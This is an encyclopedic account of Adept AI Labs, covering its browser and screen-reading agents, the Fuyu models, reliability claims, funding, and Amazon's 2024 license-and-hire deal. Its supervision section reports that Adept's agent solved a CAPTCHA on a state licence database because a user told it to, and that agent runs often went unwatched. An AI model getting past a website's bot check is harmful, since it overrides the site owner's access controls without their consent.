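# David Luan and Adept's turn toward enterprise workflow agents, 2023–2024

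## Adept's founding and its first general-purpose agent

Adept AI Labs was a San Francisco startup that trained AI models to operate software through the screen, as a person does. It started work in January 2022 under David Luan, its co-founder and chief executive. Luan wanted to build an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, such as clicking and typing, instead of only producing text. Over the next two years, the company moved from a general demonstration agent to a product for specific company workflows, which are repeatable sequences of steps in one or more programs, such as copying an invoice into accounting software. Luan and several other founders left for Amazon in 2024.

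Luan joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and led engineering there during the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He then led Google's work on large language models for about a year, as he recounted in *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a March 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. After Adept, he ran Amazon's AGI Lab in San Francisco, and GeekWire reported his departure from Amazon in 2026.

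### The founding idea

Adept announced itself on 26 April 2022. It then had a team of nine, according to Greylock, the venture firm that co-led its first funding round. Greylock listed three co-founders: Luan, Ashish Vaswani as chief scientist and Niki Parmar as chief technology officer. Vaswani and Parmar had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3 and most language models since.

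Adept's founders thought transformers had come a long way towards general intelligence but had stopped short of it, because a model like GPT-3 could write good prose and yet could not use a computer. In *Words into Action* (2022), an interview with Saam Motamedi, the Greylock partner on Adept's board, Luan said that a generative model asked to do something more or less pretends to do it, because it has no built-in notion of an action or of what a given program allows. He proposed a foundation model of the actions people take on a computer. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses.

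The team planned to train the agent using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, along with user feedback and the tutorials, videos and troubleshooting threads people already make to instruct each other. In Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022), Vaswani gave a timeline of three or four years for models that could reliably use a very large set of tools.

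In *ACT-1* (2022), Adept wrote that general intelligence is best understood as the ability to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". Luan preferred this definition to the more familiar test of outperforming people at economically valuable work, which he thought rested on an unstated assumption about what people would be for. He also considered Adept's definition tractable, because a model can practise on a computer and people's ordinary use of computers can serve as training data.

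However, the definition covers nearly all office work without setting a minimum success rate. An agent that completes a task once on video and one that completes it nearly every time could both count as able to do it, but they are very different products to a paying customer.

Adept also had not settled at the start how its agent would operate software. In April 2022, Greylock emphasized that software makers had spent decades adding APIs (interfaces through which one program can call another) to their tools. The launch release mentioned both tools and APIs. By 2024, Luan was arguing that almost no workflow has an API for every step, so an agent has to be able to use the screen. Adept seems to have become more convinced of this as it built things.

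Kahn (2022), in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, described Adept's modest first public demonstration. A user asked for the name and population of every country, and the software pulled them from a database into a table. The user then asked for a bar chart, cut it to the six largest countries, and complained that the horizontal axis was hard to read. The software angled the labels, a fix the user had not specified. This is a small example of what Luan called climbing "the ladder of abstraction," in which the system works out more of the task from less detailed instructions.

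### ACT-1

On 14 September 2022 the company showed ACT-1, short for Action Transformer. It was a large transformer that Adept had connected to an extension for the Chrome browser, and it worked in a loop:

- The user typed a request into a text box.
- The extension gave the model a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, which Adept had designed to carry over from one website to another.
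- The model chose an action on one of the page's own elements, for example clicking a button, typing in a field or scrolling.
- The page changed, the model received a new rendering, and it chose again, until it had met the request.

Choosing among the buttons and fields on a page is easier than choosing any point on a screen. But the software must first identify those elements, which is simpler in a browser than across a whole desktop. Adept did not explain what its rendering contained.

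The videos showed ACT-1 doing a variety of tasks. The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* described the best-known one, in which ACT-1 searched a property site for a house in Houston for a family of four with up to $600,000 to spend. Luan later recalled the site as Redfin. In another video, a one-sentence request completed a task in Salesforce, the customer-records software, that would ordinarily take ten or more clicks. ACT-1 also looked up answers on Wikipedia and worked across websites, finding a refrigerator for under $1,000 on Craigslist and writing to the seller through Gmail. In a spreadsheet, it added a column with the wrong formula, then corrected it after the user typed a hint. Adept presented this video as evidence that the model was "highly coachable", since one piece of feedback had been enough.

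The videos show a single model acting on several quite different sites, which was new to most viewers in 2022. They don't show how often it succeeded, and Adept gave no success rate, model size or account of the training data. The company disclosed that it had sped the videos up and acknowledged that the system was slow and could not do everything. In the write-up, Adept also made some brief promises about safety and predicted that most people would soon stop using graphical interfaces and that manuals would be for models to read.

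Adept promised much more detail in an "upcoming technical post", which does not seem to have appeared. Adept's blog index, which runs to August 2024, has no entry on how ACT-1 worked. The posts after the ACT-1 announcement cover a faster way to train transformers on long sequences (January 2023), then funding, then language and multimodal models that the company released under other names. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1* remarked at the time on how little Adept had disclosed, and the lack of detail left room for confusion. In March 2023, Forbes described the original ACT-1 as doing roughly what ChatGPT did, answering simple questions, which is hard to reconcile with videos of it clicking through Salesforce.

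### The money, and two early departures

Investors funded Adept before the technical post appeared. The company announced a $65 million Series A at launch. Greylock and Addition led the round, and the individual backers included Howie Liu, the founder of Airtable, and Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's Autopilot. On 14 March 2023 Adept announced a $350 million Series B, which brought its total funding to $415 million. General Catalyst led that round and Spark Capital co-led it.

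Microsoft, Nvidia, Atlassian Ventures and Workday Ventures also invested in the Series B. Microsoft, Atlassian and Workday sell the kind of office software an Adept agent would operate, and Nvidia makes the chips companies use to train AI models. In its funding release, Adept (2023) said it would use the money to turn its technology into a product, train and fine-tune models, and hire staff.

Forbes attributed the size of the round to the cost of training. It counted 25 employees, which put the round at $14 million per employee, and reported no plans for a hiring spree or a big acquisition, so hiring can't have been the main planned expense. Luan told the magazine that Adept had not yet reached "the optimization phase" and would first train powerful models, then work out how to make them smaller and cheaper. That order is reasonable for research, but it puts the largest bills before the revenue.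 Luan said only that a handful of partners had given "commitments and targets" on revenue, and he gave no date for a public release.

Two unnamed sources told Forbes that the round valued Adept at $1 billion or more. Luan said the core of it had closed in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT set off the rush into AI. If so, the investors committed around the time of the ACT-1 videos or soon after, when they had little to go on besides a demonstration and the team. Deep Nishar, the General Catalyst partner on the deal, spoke to Forbes about the founders' record of building such systems.

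By the time he said it, the two most celebrated founders, Vaswani and Parmar, had left. They went in late 2022 to start Essential AI, according to Garfinkle and Goldman (2024), in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*. The Information broke the news with a headline that said they had left "suddenly", and Luan declined to tell Forbes why. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Adept* (2023) named a founding team of seven that included neither of them: Luan, Maxwell Nye, Augustus Odena, Erich Elsen, Anmol Gulati, Kelsey Szot and Fred Bertsch. SiliconANGLE's *Adept, creator of an AI assistant that automates software tasks, raises $350M* (2023) still listed Vaswani and Parmar in their old posts, almost certainly because its information was out of date.

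None of the three has given a reason for the split in these accounts. As recently as that July, Parmar had told Kahn that the team was small and "very aligned to the mission", so something changed quickly. Garfinkle and Goldman describe Essential AI as pursuing a similar idea, AI agents that would be useful to business, so a loss of faith in the idea itself is an unlikely cause.

### Was Adept ever a consumer company?

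Accounts of Adept often describe a move from consumers to companies. The best evidence for that version is a May 2022 Tech Brew article, which described an assistant for "the layperson" and a "direct-to-consumer approach". Vaswani gave an everyday example in which friends want to see the latest Marvel film, and the assistant checks their calendars, picks a cinema at a fair distance from everyone, buys the tickets and emails the group. He said that in an ideal world the models would have millions of users.

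The phrase "direct-to-consumer" is the reporter's, however, and came up in a comparison with robotic process automation (RPA), an older kind of office software that follows scripted steps. A company buys RPA from a specialist vendor, its staff document their workflows, and the vendor builds custom automations to fit them. Luan was explaining that Adept would skip this process and offer one product that worked for anyone. He also said the market would be different, so the consumer reading has some basis. But most of the tasks in the same article are office work, such as making slides for a team presentation.

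The company's other statements from 2022 point the same way. In the headline of its launch release, Adept offered to "lend a hand to knowledge workers", people who mainly handle information. Its launch post, quoted in *Import AI 293* (Clark, 2022), described the assistant working in Airtable, Photoshop, Tableau, Twilio and an ATS, the software recruiters use to track applicants. Greylock gave the example of an expense report. In July, Kahn wrote of assistants for "a wide range of business tasks", and Vaswani told him he hoped the software would one day answer a request as loose as "tell me how my customers are churning?", meaning how a business is losing customers.

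By comparison, the ACT-1 videos seem to mix household and business tasks. Finding a house or a refrigerator is a household errand, Salesforce is business software, and a spreadsheet could be either. The house search may have made a good video because anyone can follow it without knowing the software. It is weak evidence that Adept planned to sell to house-hunters, and the company did not put a consumer product on sale alongside it.

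Adept's funding release of March 2023 repeated its launch promise nearly word for word. The company still had the long-term ambition of building an AI teammate that could use every software tool and API, "for every knowledge worker". General Catalyst expected the product to work for all such workers out of the box, and Luan told Forbes that he wanted to build the best AI teammate possible "for everybody".

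Luan told Latent Space a year later that Adept had "always been focused" on an enterprise product, which is about half right. Adept focused on work from the first week, but the early descriptions are of a tool that an individual could pick up and use, and they don't specify whether that person or an employer would pay. In the same interview, Luan ruled out selling to individuals. He said Adept did not sell "bottom up products", the kind that staff adopt for themselves before their company buys, and that it was not an extension for people to download, although ACT-1 had run in one.

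The biggest change was in the breadth of what Adept promised, and it came after the Series B. Adept also settled who its buyers would be, a question it had left open. By March 2024, Luan described Adept as working with large startups and Fortune 500 firms on one set of complex workflows at a time. Even when Adept opened a browser tool, Adept Experiments, to outsiders in November 2023, it said the tool showed capabilities it was building for enterprise use (Adept, 2023).

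## How Adept's enterprise workflow product worked

By March 2024, Luan thought an agent for businesses had to be reliable before it could be general. He told Latent Space that the agent demos that followed ACT-1 worked about 60% of the time. Large companies, he said, can't use anything that falls short of "the nines of reliability", engineers' shorthand for success rates such as 99% or 99.9%. One customer's workflow ended with a truck being sent out, so a failed run could waste money and a driver's trip.

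One of the hosts suggested that it is tempting to make an agent more reliable by making it less general. Luan agreed that the best systems face this trade-off, but he thought many companies could still improve both reliability and generality at once. He wanted to frame the problem so that each new use only required more data, without prescribing the steps so tightly that the model could do nothing else. The host then asked whether Adept fine-tuned one in-house model for each customer, but did not get an answer. A separately tuned model for every customer would look a lot like the custom automation projects Luan had promised in 2022 to avoid.

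Luan also wanted Adept to control the whole system. OpenAI and others sold developers access to a model through an API and left them to build the product. Adept was "not here to sell you tokens", the small pieces of text those companies charge for. He expected general models to become a commodity as Meta's freely available Llama models improved and the largest companies spent more on compute. He also said that many of the agent's failures had nothing to do with the model. Sometimes the software that carried out the clicks was so unreliable that a person working through it would have failed too, which a company selling only a model couldn't fix.

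In the same interview, Luan denied that Adept was a research lab and said it did research only to build useful agents. When a customer needed a task the agent couldn't do, Adept turned the task into an internal test and worked on it until the agent passed. But Adept had introduced itself in April 2022 as "an ML research and product lab", and when it announced its Fuyu-Heavy model two months before the interview, Adept (2024) still listed "fundamental scaling research" first among its research projects. Luan was answering a question about why people should work at Adept instead of Imbue, another agent startup, so his denial was partly a recruiting pitch. He was probably describing Adept's priorities, since the company was still training large models from scratch.

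### One invoice through Workflows

Adept made part of this product public on 9 November 2023, when it opened Adept Experiments with a single tool called Workflows. Adept said the most valuable tasks had turned out to be specific to a person, a job or a company. Even adding a sales lead to a customer database differs greatly between companies.

One of Adept's examples was an accounting manager who receives contractors' invoices by email and has to enter them into accounts-payable software, which tracks the bills a company owes. Adept did not print the full list of steps, but from its account of the tool, a run would go roughly like this:

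1. The manager describes the task in plain language and sets it up as a list of actions such as "click" and "type".
2. The tool takes in the screen as pixels. The model finds the attached invoice and returns the coordinates of the place to click.
3. The model reads the invoice number and the total cost.
4. In the accounts-payable software, the model finds each field, and the tool clicks on it and types the value with keystrokes.
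5. If the task needs something else, such as a budget code, the tool asks the manager for it.
6. While the manager is creating or testing the workflow, the tool performs one action at a time. Later it can run all of them automatically, with each step visible.

*General UX*, one user's notes on the tool, describes a small Chrome plug-in that displayed the steps as blocks, with the code in a separate advanced view. The agent moved its own cursor, labelled "Adept", and left the user's mouse free. The user liked this because older automation tools often took over the cursor, but found the small panel awkward for building anything complicated.

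Adept's other examples were mostly office chores, such as moving a job candidate to the next interview round or copying details from an insurance claim into a form, though the last was ordering dinner. An experienced Shopify user could also teach the tool to create discount codes, and a new store manager could then run the workflow without knowing the software.

Workflows took more effort to use than the ACT-1 videos had suggested. Users had to set out the steps instead of typing a single request, and Adept warned that this often took "careful prompting". The company expected users to give higher-level instructions later. Amelia Wattenberger, a designer at Adept, argued in *Climbing the Ladder of Abstraction* (2023) that AI tools should let people move easily between the details of a task and the larger goal. Workflows started near the detailed end of that range, where there is less for the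 model to get wrong.

### How the model read the screen

Workflows used ACT-2, a model Adept fine-tuned from its Fuyu family of multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Adept tuned ACT-2 to understand interfaces and office documents and to choose actions. Adept sometimes used separate language models for simple jobs such as composing text.

Unlike ACT-1, ACT-2 worked from an image of the screen. This is harder than choosing from a page's own elements, but it also works where the page's code is of little use. Adept's example was Bing Maps, which draws its map as one flat image, so a program that searches the code for a button finds nothing there. Working from pixels also saved Adept from building hundreds of API connections. In principle, the method works with any software displayed on a screen, although the public tool ran only in a browser.

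Most multimodal models of the time consisted mainly of a language model and an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a form the language model can use. According to Data Phoenix's *Adept is open sourcing its small multimodal model Fuyu-8B*, developers trained the encoder first. They then trained it together with the language model on low-resolution images, and sometimes again on high-resolution ones.

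Fuyu has no image encoder. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* sets out the alternative:

- The software cuts the image into small patches and treats each patch as a list of pixel values.
- It multiplies each list by a learned matrix. The result is a vector, a list of numbers of the same length as the one the model uses for a piece of text.
- The patches enter the transformer row by row, from the top left, as words enter it in a sentence.
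- A special marker at the end of each row tells the model that a new row is starting.

If each patch is 30 pixels square, a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels becomes 36 rows of 64 patches, or 2,304 in all. A screen of a different size gives a different number of patches. This suits office work because shrinking a screenshot to a fixed size can blur the small print on an invoice, and Fuyu can take the image as it is. An agent also has to look at the screen again after almost every action, so delays add up. Analytics India Magazine reported that Fuyu-8B, the small version Adept released on 17 October 2023, could respond to large images in under 100 milliseconds.

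Luan thought training data mattered as much as design. He complained to Latent Space that researchers trained most multimodal models on photographs of things like cats and dogs, when the economic value lay in charts, tables, receipts, PDFs and interfaces. Adept built its own collection of such material but did not use it for the public Fuyu models, so outsiders who tried Fuyu-8B were testing the design of Adept's product model without its most relevant training data.

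The published scores also come from tests that don't involve completing a workflow. Fuyu-8B scored 74.2 on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, compared with 80 for the larger LLaVA 1.5. On AI2D, a test of understanding diagrams, Fuyu-8B scored 64.5 and Qwen-VL scored 62.3. Fuyu-Heavy, a much stronger model that followed in January 2024, beat Google's Gemini Pro by 48.3 to 47.9 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Adept called Fuyu-Heavy the third most capable multimodal model in the world and said it would "shortly" power the enterprise product. Adept had internal tests for agents but did not publish the results.

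### What the script fixed and what it left to the model

Users who wanted more control could write workflows in Adept Workflow Language (AWL), a cut-down version of JavaScript with added commands that call Adept's models. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor*, a guide for Experiments users, includes a screenshot from 3 November 2023, so AWL was already in use when Experiments opened.

The guide has a two-line example for a page of financial information. One line asks the model for the company's latest market value and prints the answer, "$3.754 billion". The other clicks on "The topmost 10-Q", a quarterly financial report. The guide also mentions variables and "if" statements. For the invoice task, these could fit together as follows (the commands for clicking and asking are Adept's, and the rest is an illustration):

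```
click("The attached invoice");
let paid = answerQuestionAboutScreen(
  "Is this invoice marked as paid? Answer yes or no.");
if (paid == "no") {
  click("New bill");
}
```

The script fixes the order of the steps, the question and the rule for what happens next. The model has to find the invoice on the screen, judge whether it is marked as paid, and find the button for a new bill. The script contains no coordinates, so it should still work if the button moves to the other side of the page. But it depends on the exact wording of the model's answer. In ordinary JavaScript, "No." with a capital letter and a full stop would not match "no", and the program would skip the bill without any error.

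Adept published its main public description of AWL on 23 August 2024, eight weeks after Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported that Luan was leaving. The product it describes may therefore differ from what customers had under Luan. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, a command such as click("Compose") made the model draw a box around the matching item on the screen and pass the box's four coordinates to the software that performed the click.

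A broader command, act(), took an instruction in plain language. The model planned the steps, issued its own commands, and checked the screen after each action to see whether it had worked. Adept wrote the same workflow in three ways to show how strict or loose the instructions could be. One version used only commands to open pages and click, another mixed these with act(), and the last was entirely in plain language. The stricter versions were more predictable, while the looser ones could adapt when a website changed. Even the strictest version relied on the model to find the right button.

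Adept also took a workflow that read a person's details from a PDF and created a sales lead in HubSpot, a customer database, and adapted it for Salesforce. Changing the web address and a few field names took under five minutes. Kim (2024), in *Adept Unveils Advanced AI Agents with Multimodal Capabilities*, also described the change as minimal. If that was typical, it is an advantage over older scripted automation, where switching to a new program can mean starting again. But this was only one example, and an easy one because the two databases are similar.

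### Who could use it, and how often it worked

Anyone could ask to join Adept Experiments, which admitted new users on a rolling basis, while companies had to fill in an inquiry form. By November 2023, Adept had its first enterprise customers and was choosing "a small number of additional partners for 2024". In March 2024, Luan told Latent Space that Adept had no capacity left to bring on customers that quarter, but he didn't say how many it had. He presented this as good news, and it does suggest demand. It also suggests that each new customer took a lot of staff time, which is a problem for a company that hoped to sell a ready-to-use product.

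Experiments users and enterprise customers got different products. Luan described Experiments as a place to try out design ideas, and said it shared underlying code with the enterprise version. Adept wrote that Workflows handled some websites better than others, and that enterprise customers had over 95% reliability because Adept worked with them directly to set up their workflows.

That is the only reliability figure in the announcement. Adept gave no test set, task list or sample size for it and did not define success, so a run that finished after a person corrected it may or may not have counted. The figure could also refer to individual steps instead of complete workflows, which would make a very large difference.

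If each step independently has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *pⁿ*. An invoice with ten fields, each needing a click and some typing, takes at least 20 steps.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.74% | 95% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would still spoil almost one invoice in five. To complete 95% of them, it needs a success rate of about 99.7% per step. The 60% that Luan gave for typical demos corresponds to about 97.5% per step, so reaching Adept's claimed figure from there means cutting the errors at each step roughly tenfold. This supports Luan's emphasis on reliability and helps explain why Adept worked on the software that does the clicking as well as the model.

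In practice, the steps in a run are not independent. An agent that checks its last action can notice a missed click and try again, which raises the success rate for the whole run, but a website redesign can break every run at once. The table gives a sense of scale but can't be used to confirm or refute Adept's number.

If the 95% does refer to whole workflows, a company with 1,000 invoices a month would still have up to 50 failures to deal with. Luan said that "a good chunk of the time" a failed run just stops, the agent registers the failure, and a person takes over. That is much better than a wrong payment, but in other cases an error such as a misread total might go into the accounts without stopping the run. Adept gave no figure for such errors, which would worry an accounts department most. The 95% also falls short of 99%, or two nines, on the scale Luan himself used for reliability.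 Amazon AGI Lab's *Building AI agents that actually work* later gave a figure of 90% for Nova Act, the agent Luan's team built at Amazon.

### Supervision and safety

When it announced ACT-1 in 2022, Adept acknowledged that its models could cause harm if people misused them or if the models did not follow users' preferences. It promised to put human feedback at the centre of the company and to evaluate its models on how well they satisfied users. It planned to counter misuse with unspecified machine-learning techniques and "careful, staged deployment".

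By November 2023, Adept's main safeguard was human-in-the-loop supervision, in which a person can see, approve or correct the agent's steps. Adept said it chose this design because it shared the wider concern about fully autonomous agents. The agent's requests for missing information, its one-step-at-a-time mode and its visible actions all fit this design. Adept also admitted users gradually, which fits its promise of staged deployment, but a company with too few staff to set up customers would have done the same.

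Luan also had a commercial reason for keeping people involved. He told Latent Space that an agent working alongside staff would always attempt tasks slightly beyond its ability, and that the staff's corrections would become training data. Keeping its promise about human feedback would therefore also help Adept improve the product. He said the people whose jobs the agent was introduced into were the most excited about it, because they could hand over the dull parts and become supervisors.

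However, the same arrangement weakens supervision, because the agent's steps are visible but nobody is necessarily watching them. Luan's supervisors had several runs going at once and could click into any of them to see what the agent had done. Adept's recruiter left a workflow running in a background tab while doing something else. Adept did not say that a person had to approve an action before it took effect, even a hard-to-reverse one like sending a truck.

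There is also little evidence that anyone outside Adept checked these safeguards. Adept's announcements of Experiments and Fuyu-Heavy include no results on how well the agent followed users' preferences, how often supervisors caught its mistakes, or how it responded to attempted misuse. The tests Adept made from customers' tasks would measure only whether the agent could do the work. Adept released Fuyu-8B without added protection against undesirable outputs, and its model card limited the model to research.

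The only outside check Adept announced was of its data security. On 1 May 2024, Adept (2024) reported that the accounting firm Marcum had found it compliant with SOC 2 Type 1, a common standard for companies that handle customer data. Data security mattered because the agent could see whatever was on an employee's screen. But a Type 1 audit covers only whether a company has suitable controls on a single date, here 28 March 2024. Adept was still working towards Type 2, which tests whether the controls work over a period of months. Neither type covers whether an agent clicks on the right thing. Adept showed the report only to current and potential customers who signed a confidentiality agreement.

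In one workflow from the August 2024 post, the agent took a contractor's details from a PDF and searched a state database for an active licence. Along the way, it solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. Adept explained that the agent did this "because it was instructed to do so", 4o4-ai reported. The database's owner might have objected, but Adept's promises covered only its users' preferences. Supervision would not have solved this problem, because the user got the result they wanted and a person watching every step would have had no reason to object.

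## Capital needs, sale talks and the Amazon deal

Adept spent heavily both on training its own foundation models and on building a product that its staff had to fit to each customer's workflows. Customer fees could in principle have covered the product work, but Adept had to pay for the models first, and it needed better ones whenever its rivals improved.

### Two sets of bills

Adept did not publish its compute bill. The best evidence of the scale is *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, in which Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023) discuss training on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators and the hardware errors they found in Adept's own large runs.

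In this kind of run, each machine uses its share of the data to work out how the model should change. The machines add up these changes, and each then updates its own copy of the model. If one chip gets a calculation wrong, the mistake can reach every copy.

The team first noticed a problem when a run produced a result that was not a number. They restarted it from a saved copy on the same machines, and it failed at a different point. Training normally varies a little from run to run, so they configured the software to give identical results every time. The results still differed, which left the hardware as the likely cause. They ran the same job separately on every machine, and in less than 1,000 seconds one gave a different result. After they replaced that machine, the main run continued for weeks without the fault.

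Other faults changed a number slightly without causing a crash. To catch some of these, the team began comparing the machines' copies of the model at intervals. When they found an error, they could go back to a saved copy from before it, but they lost all the computing done since.

As a rough estimate not based on Adept's own figures, renting 4,000 accelerators for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $70 million. Adept could have paid that for a few years out of the $415 million it had raised. The financial pressure therefore probably came less from the models it had already trained than from the much larger ones it would need next.

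Adept's other expenses grew with its number of customers. The company had credited its reliability of over 95% to working directly with enterprise customers, which takes staff. It had 25 employees in March 2023 and around 100 by June 2024, according to the LinkedIn count that GeekWire reported, though such counts are rough.

Adept did not publish its revenue. Garfinkle and Goldman wrote in June 2024 that it had struggled to win major commercial customers. A month later, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) that Adept had "failed to launch successful commercial products". According to DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Onboards Adept*, the company had planned to release a full agent product in 2024. When the Amazon deal came halfway through that year, Adept had not strictly missed its target, but it had little to sell.

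### The competition

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day Adept announced its Series B. Google followed with Gemini in December 2023 and Anthropic with Claude 3 in March 2024. By then a business could pay any of the three companies for access to a model that could read images, rather than paying to train its own.

Renting a model was also getting cheaper. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo and ran twice as fast, according to the newsletter Smol AI. It came with a desktop app that could read the user's screen, which Smol AI saw as a challenge to startups building desktop agents. Adept's agent also had to click and type, but reading the screen depended more on having a good model, and Adept was paying to build that model itself.

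Auto-GPT, a free agent that used GPT-4 to generate its own subtasks, appeared in spring 2023, and the startup Cognition showed a coding agent called Devin in March 2024. Neither was a direct substitute for Adept's product. Microsoft's Copilot assistants were probably a bigger commercial threat, because Microsoft could add them to office software that companies already had. Amazon had also introduced an assistant for businesses, Amazon Q, in 2023.

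### Talks with Meta and Microsoft

Almost everything known about the sale talks comes from anonymous sources. The Information broke the story in spring 2024, which Garfinkle and Goldman date to May. One person with direct knowledge of the talks told the publication that Adept's leaders had spent recent months discussing a sale or a strategic partnership with large technology companies. Meta was one of them, though an acquisition was unlikely. The article linked the talks to the high cost of training and running models and to competition from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

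"Recent months" could include March, when Luan told Latent Space that Adept had no capacity left for new customers that quarter. A startup can have more interested customers than it can serve and still be short of money for models.

On 18 June, Garfinkle and Goldman reported in Fortune, citing three sources, that Adept had also been in talks with Microsoft, which was already an investor and had a commercial agreement with the startup. Two of the sources said Adept had signed a term sheet from Microsoft, which sets out the main terms of a deal before the full contract, but that it was not for a standard acquisition. One of the two knew of the term sheet second-hand, from a senior person at Adept.

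Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw responded on the record that Microsoft had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". This ruled out an acquisition, but Shaw did not address hiring Adept's staff and licensing its technology. Microsoft had made that kind of deal with Inflection AI, a chatbot startup, in March 2024, hiring most of its staff and paying about $650 million for a license without buying the company. Shaw's denial and the reported term sheet could therefore both be accurate.

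None of these reports explains why a Microsoft deal did not go ahead. One possible reason, guessed from the timing, is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, was already looking into the Inflection deal by early June, which would have made a second one awkward. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) cited unnamed sources who said Meta had decided against a tie-up. Meta declined to comment.

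### The deal of 28 June 2024

Adept and Amazon announced their agreement on a Friday, ten days after the Fortune report. The main terms are well documented because Adept published a statement and Amazon gave reporters a staff memo from Rohit Prasad, the head of its artificial general intelligence (AGI) group.

Amazon's agreement with Adept was a license-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acquihire, in which a large company hires a startup's core team and licenses its technology without buying the company. In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a startup to get its staff.

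Luan and four other co-founders (Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot) moved to Amazon with other employees. Most of them joined a team under Luan, who reported to Prasad, while a few product designers went to Amazon's devices division. Prasad did not mention Anmol Gulati or Fred Bertsch, the other two people on General Catalyst's 2023 list of founders.

Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, multimodal models and "a few datasets". The license was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using them and license them to others. Amazon agreed to pay a fee but would not disclose the amount.

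Adept remained a separate company with the same owners. Zach Brock, its head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product.

Accounts of how many people remained at Adept don't quite match. Amazon told GeekWire and Reuters that about 20 would stay. Heath reports in *This is Big Tech's playbook for swallowing the AI industry* that Amazon also told The Verge it had hired "close to" 66% of the employees. This is consistent with *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, in which Albergotti (2024) later reported that Adept still had about a third of its staff.

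If Adept had 100 employees, as LinkedIn suggested, a third would be well over 20. But if it had about 60, 40 left and 20 stayed, which fits all of Amazon's figures. Some people may also have left Adept without joining Amazon. Either way, Prasad's memo, which mentioned five founders and "a few other" team members, understated the size of the move.

### Why Adept said it did the deal

Adept said that pursuing both general intelligence and an enterprise agent "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". It preferred to focus on agents, and would rely on its existing models, its data and its software for operating websites.

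Heath took the statement to mean that Adept was running out of money. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information thought the real lesson was that selling AI to businesses is hard without many existing customers, because companies that had them were adopting the latest AI quickly. Both interpretations go further than the statement, in which Adept admitted only that it needed a new funding round to train its next model, not that it was unable to pay its staff. Palazzolo's explanation fits the reports of weak sales, which would also have made it harder to raise money, so the two explanations may describe much the same problem.

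Adept was more positive about the product in its statement. Neowin's *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept* reproduced a passage in which the company wrote of "happy beta customers" and said it had deployed the agent in "mission-critical production environments" and automated workflows with "up to dozens of steps". The last of these is a strong technical claim, because even rare errors add up over a workflow that long. But Adept did not name the customers or say how many there were, how often the long workflows succeeded, or what anyone paid.

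The claim does not contradict Reuters' harsher verdict, because a product in "beta" is normally still being tested. A few satisfied testers do not amount to a successful commercial launch, even if they were using the agent for important work.

### Who got the money

In July 2024 Reuters could not establish whether Amazon had compensated Adept's investors. On 2 August Albergotti reported in Semafor, citing people briefed on the matter, that the investors, who had put in $414 million, would roughly get their money back and that Adept would receive around $25 million.

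Adept's co-founders arranged to repay the investors from Amazon's payment, according to Albergotti's sources, some of whom said Luan oversaw the process. Amazon did not pay the investors directly. Luan did not respond to Albergotti's request for comment. The two amounts total almost $440 million, which would be roughly the size of Amazon's payment if it covered both. Neither company has confirmed these figures.

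Getting $414 million back was a poor result for investors in a company with a reported value of at least $1 billion, though they also kept their shares in what remained of it. Albergotti pointed out that venture investors need large returns, not just their money back, but that Adept's investors could have lost everything. He thought the founders had repaid them partly to protect their own reputations, since they might want to raise money for another startup.

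Albergotti also argued that Amazon wanted only Adept's people. Amazon had told him that it was not interested in owning the startup's business or technology. However, Prasad had told his staff that the licensed technology "will accelerate our roadmap" for agents that automate workflows. Amazon could have wanted to use the technology without owning it, but the license seems to have been more than a way to pay back investors.

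The company that remained could have employed 20 or 30 people for a few years with $25 million, provided it did not try to train another large model. That is consistent with Adept's plan to use its existing models.

### The regulators

US companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large acquisitions, but not before hiring people. On 11 July, Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren argued in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) that Amazon had "effectively acquired" Adept while avoiding this step, and asked the FTC to investigate. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which they described as a competitor of Adept in building general-purpose models.

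Five days later, Reuters reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the FTC had informally asked Amazon for more details of the deal. CNBC and Albergotti separately confirmed the inquiry. Such informal inquiries don't always lead to an investigation. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment to Reuters.

The FTC inquiry has no known outcome. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) said in a February letter that the 2024 letter had prompted the inquiry. The timing makes that plausible, though Reuters did not report when or why the FTC had contacted Amazon. The senators did not mention any finding or penalty in the Adept case.

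They set out the legal argument against such deals. Under a federal regulation, if companies structure a transaction to avoid the notification rules, regulators must judge it by its substance rather than its structure. To apply that rule to Adept, regulators would have to show that avoiding review was a purpose of the deal. Amazon could reply that it had left the company, its product and its ownership in place. In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency would review acquihires. By then, Meta, Google and Nvidia had made broadly similar deals with other startups.

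### What happened afterwards

Most of the founders did not stay at Amazon for long. Elsen left after four months and later joined Databricks, a data software company, GeekWire reported in 2026. Odena and Nye left after about a year for Meta, which had earlier turned down a tie-up with Adept. When Luan left in 2026, Szot was the only one of the five founders still at Amazon.

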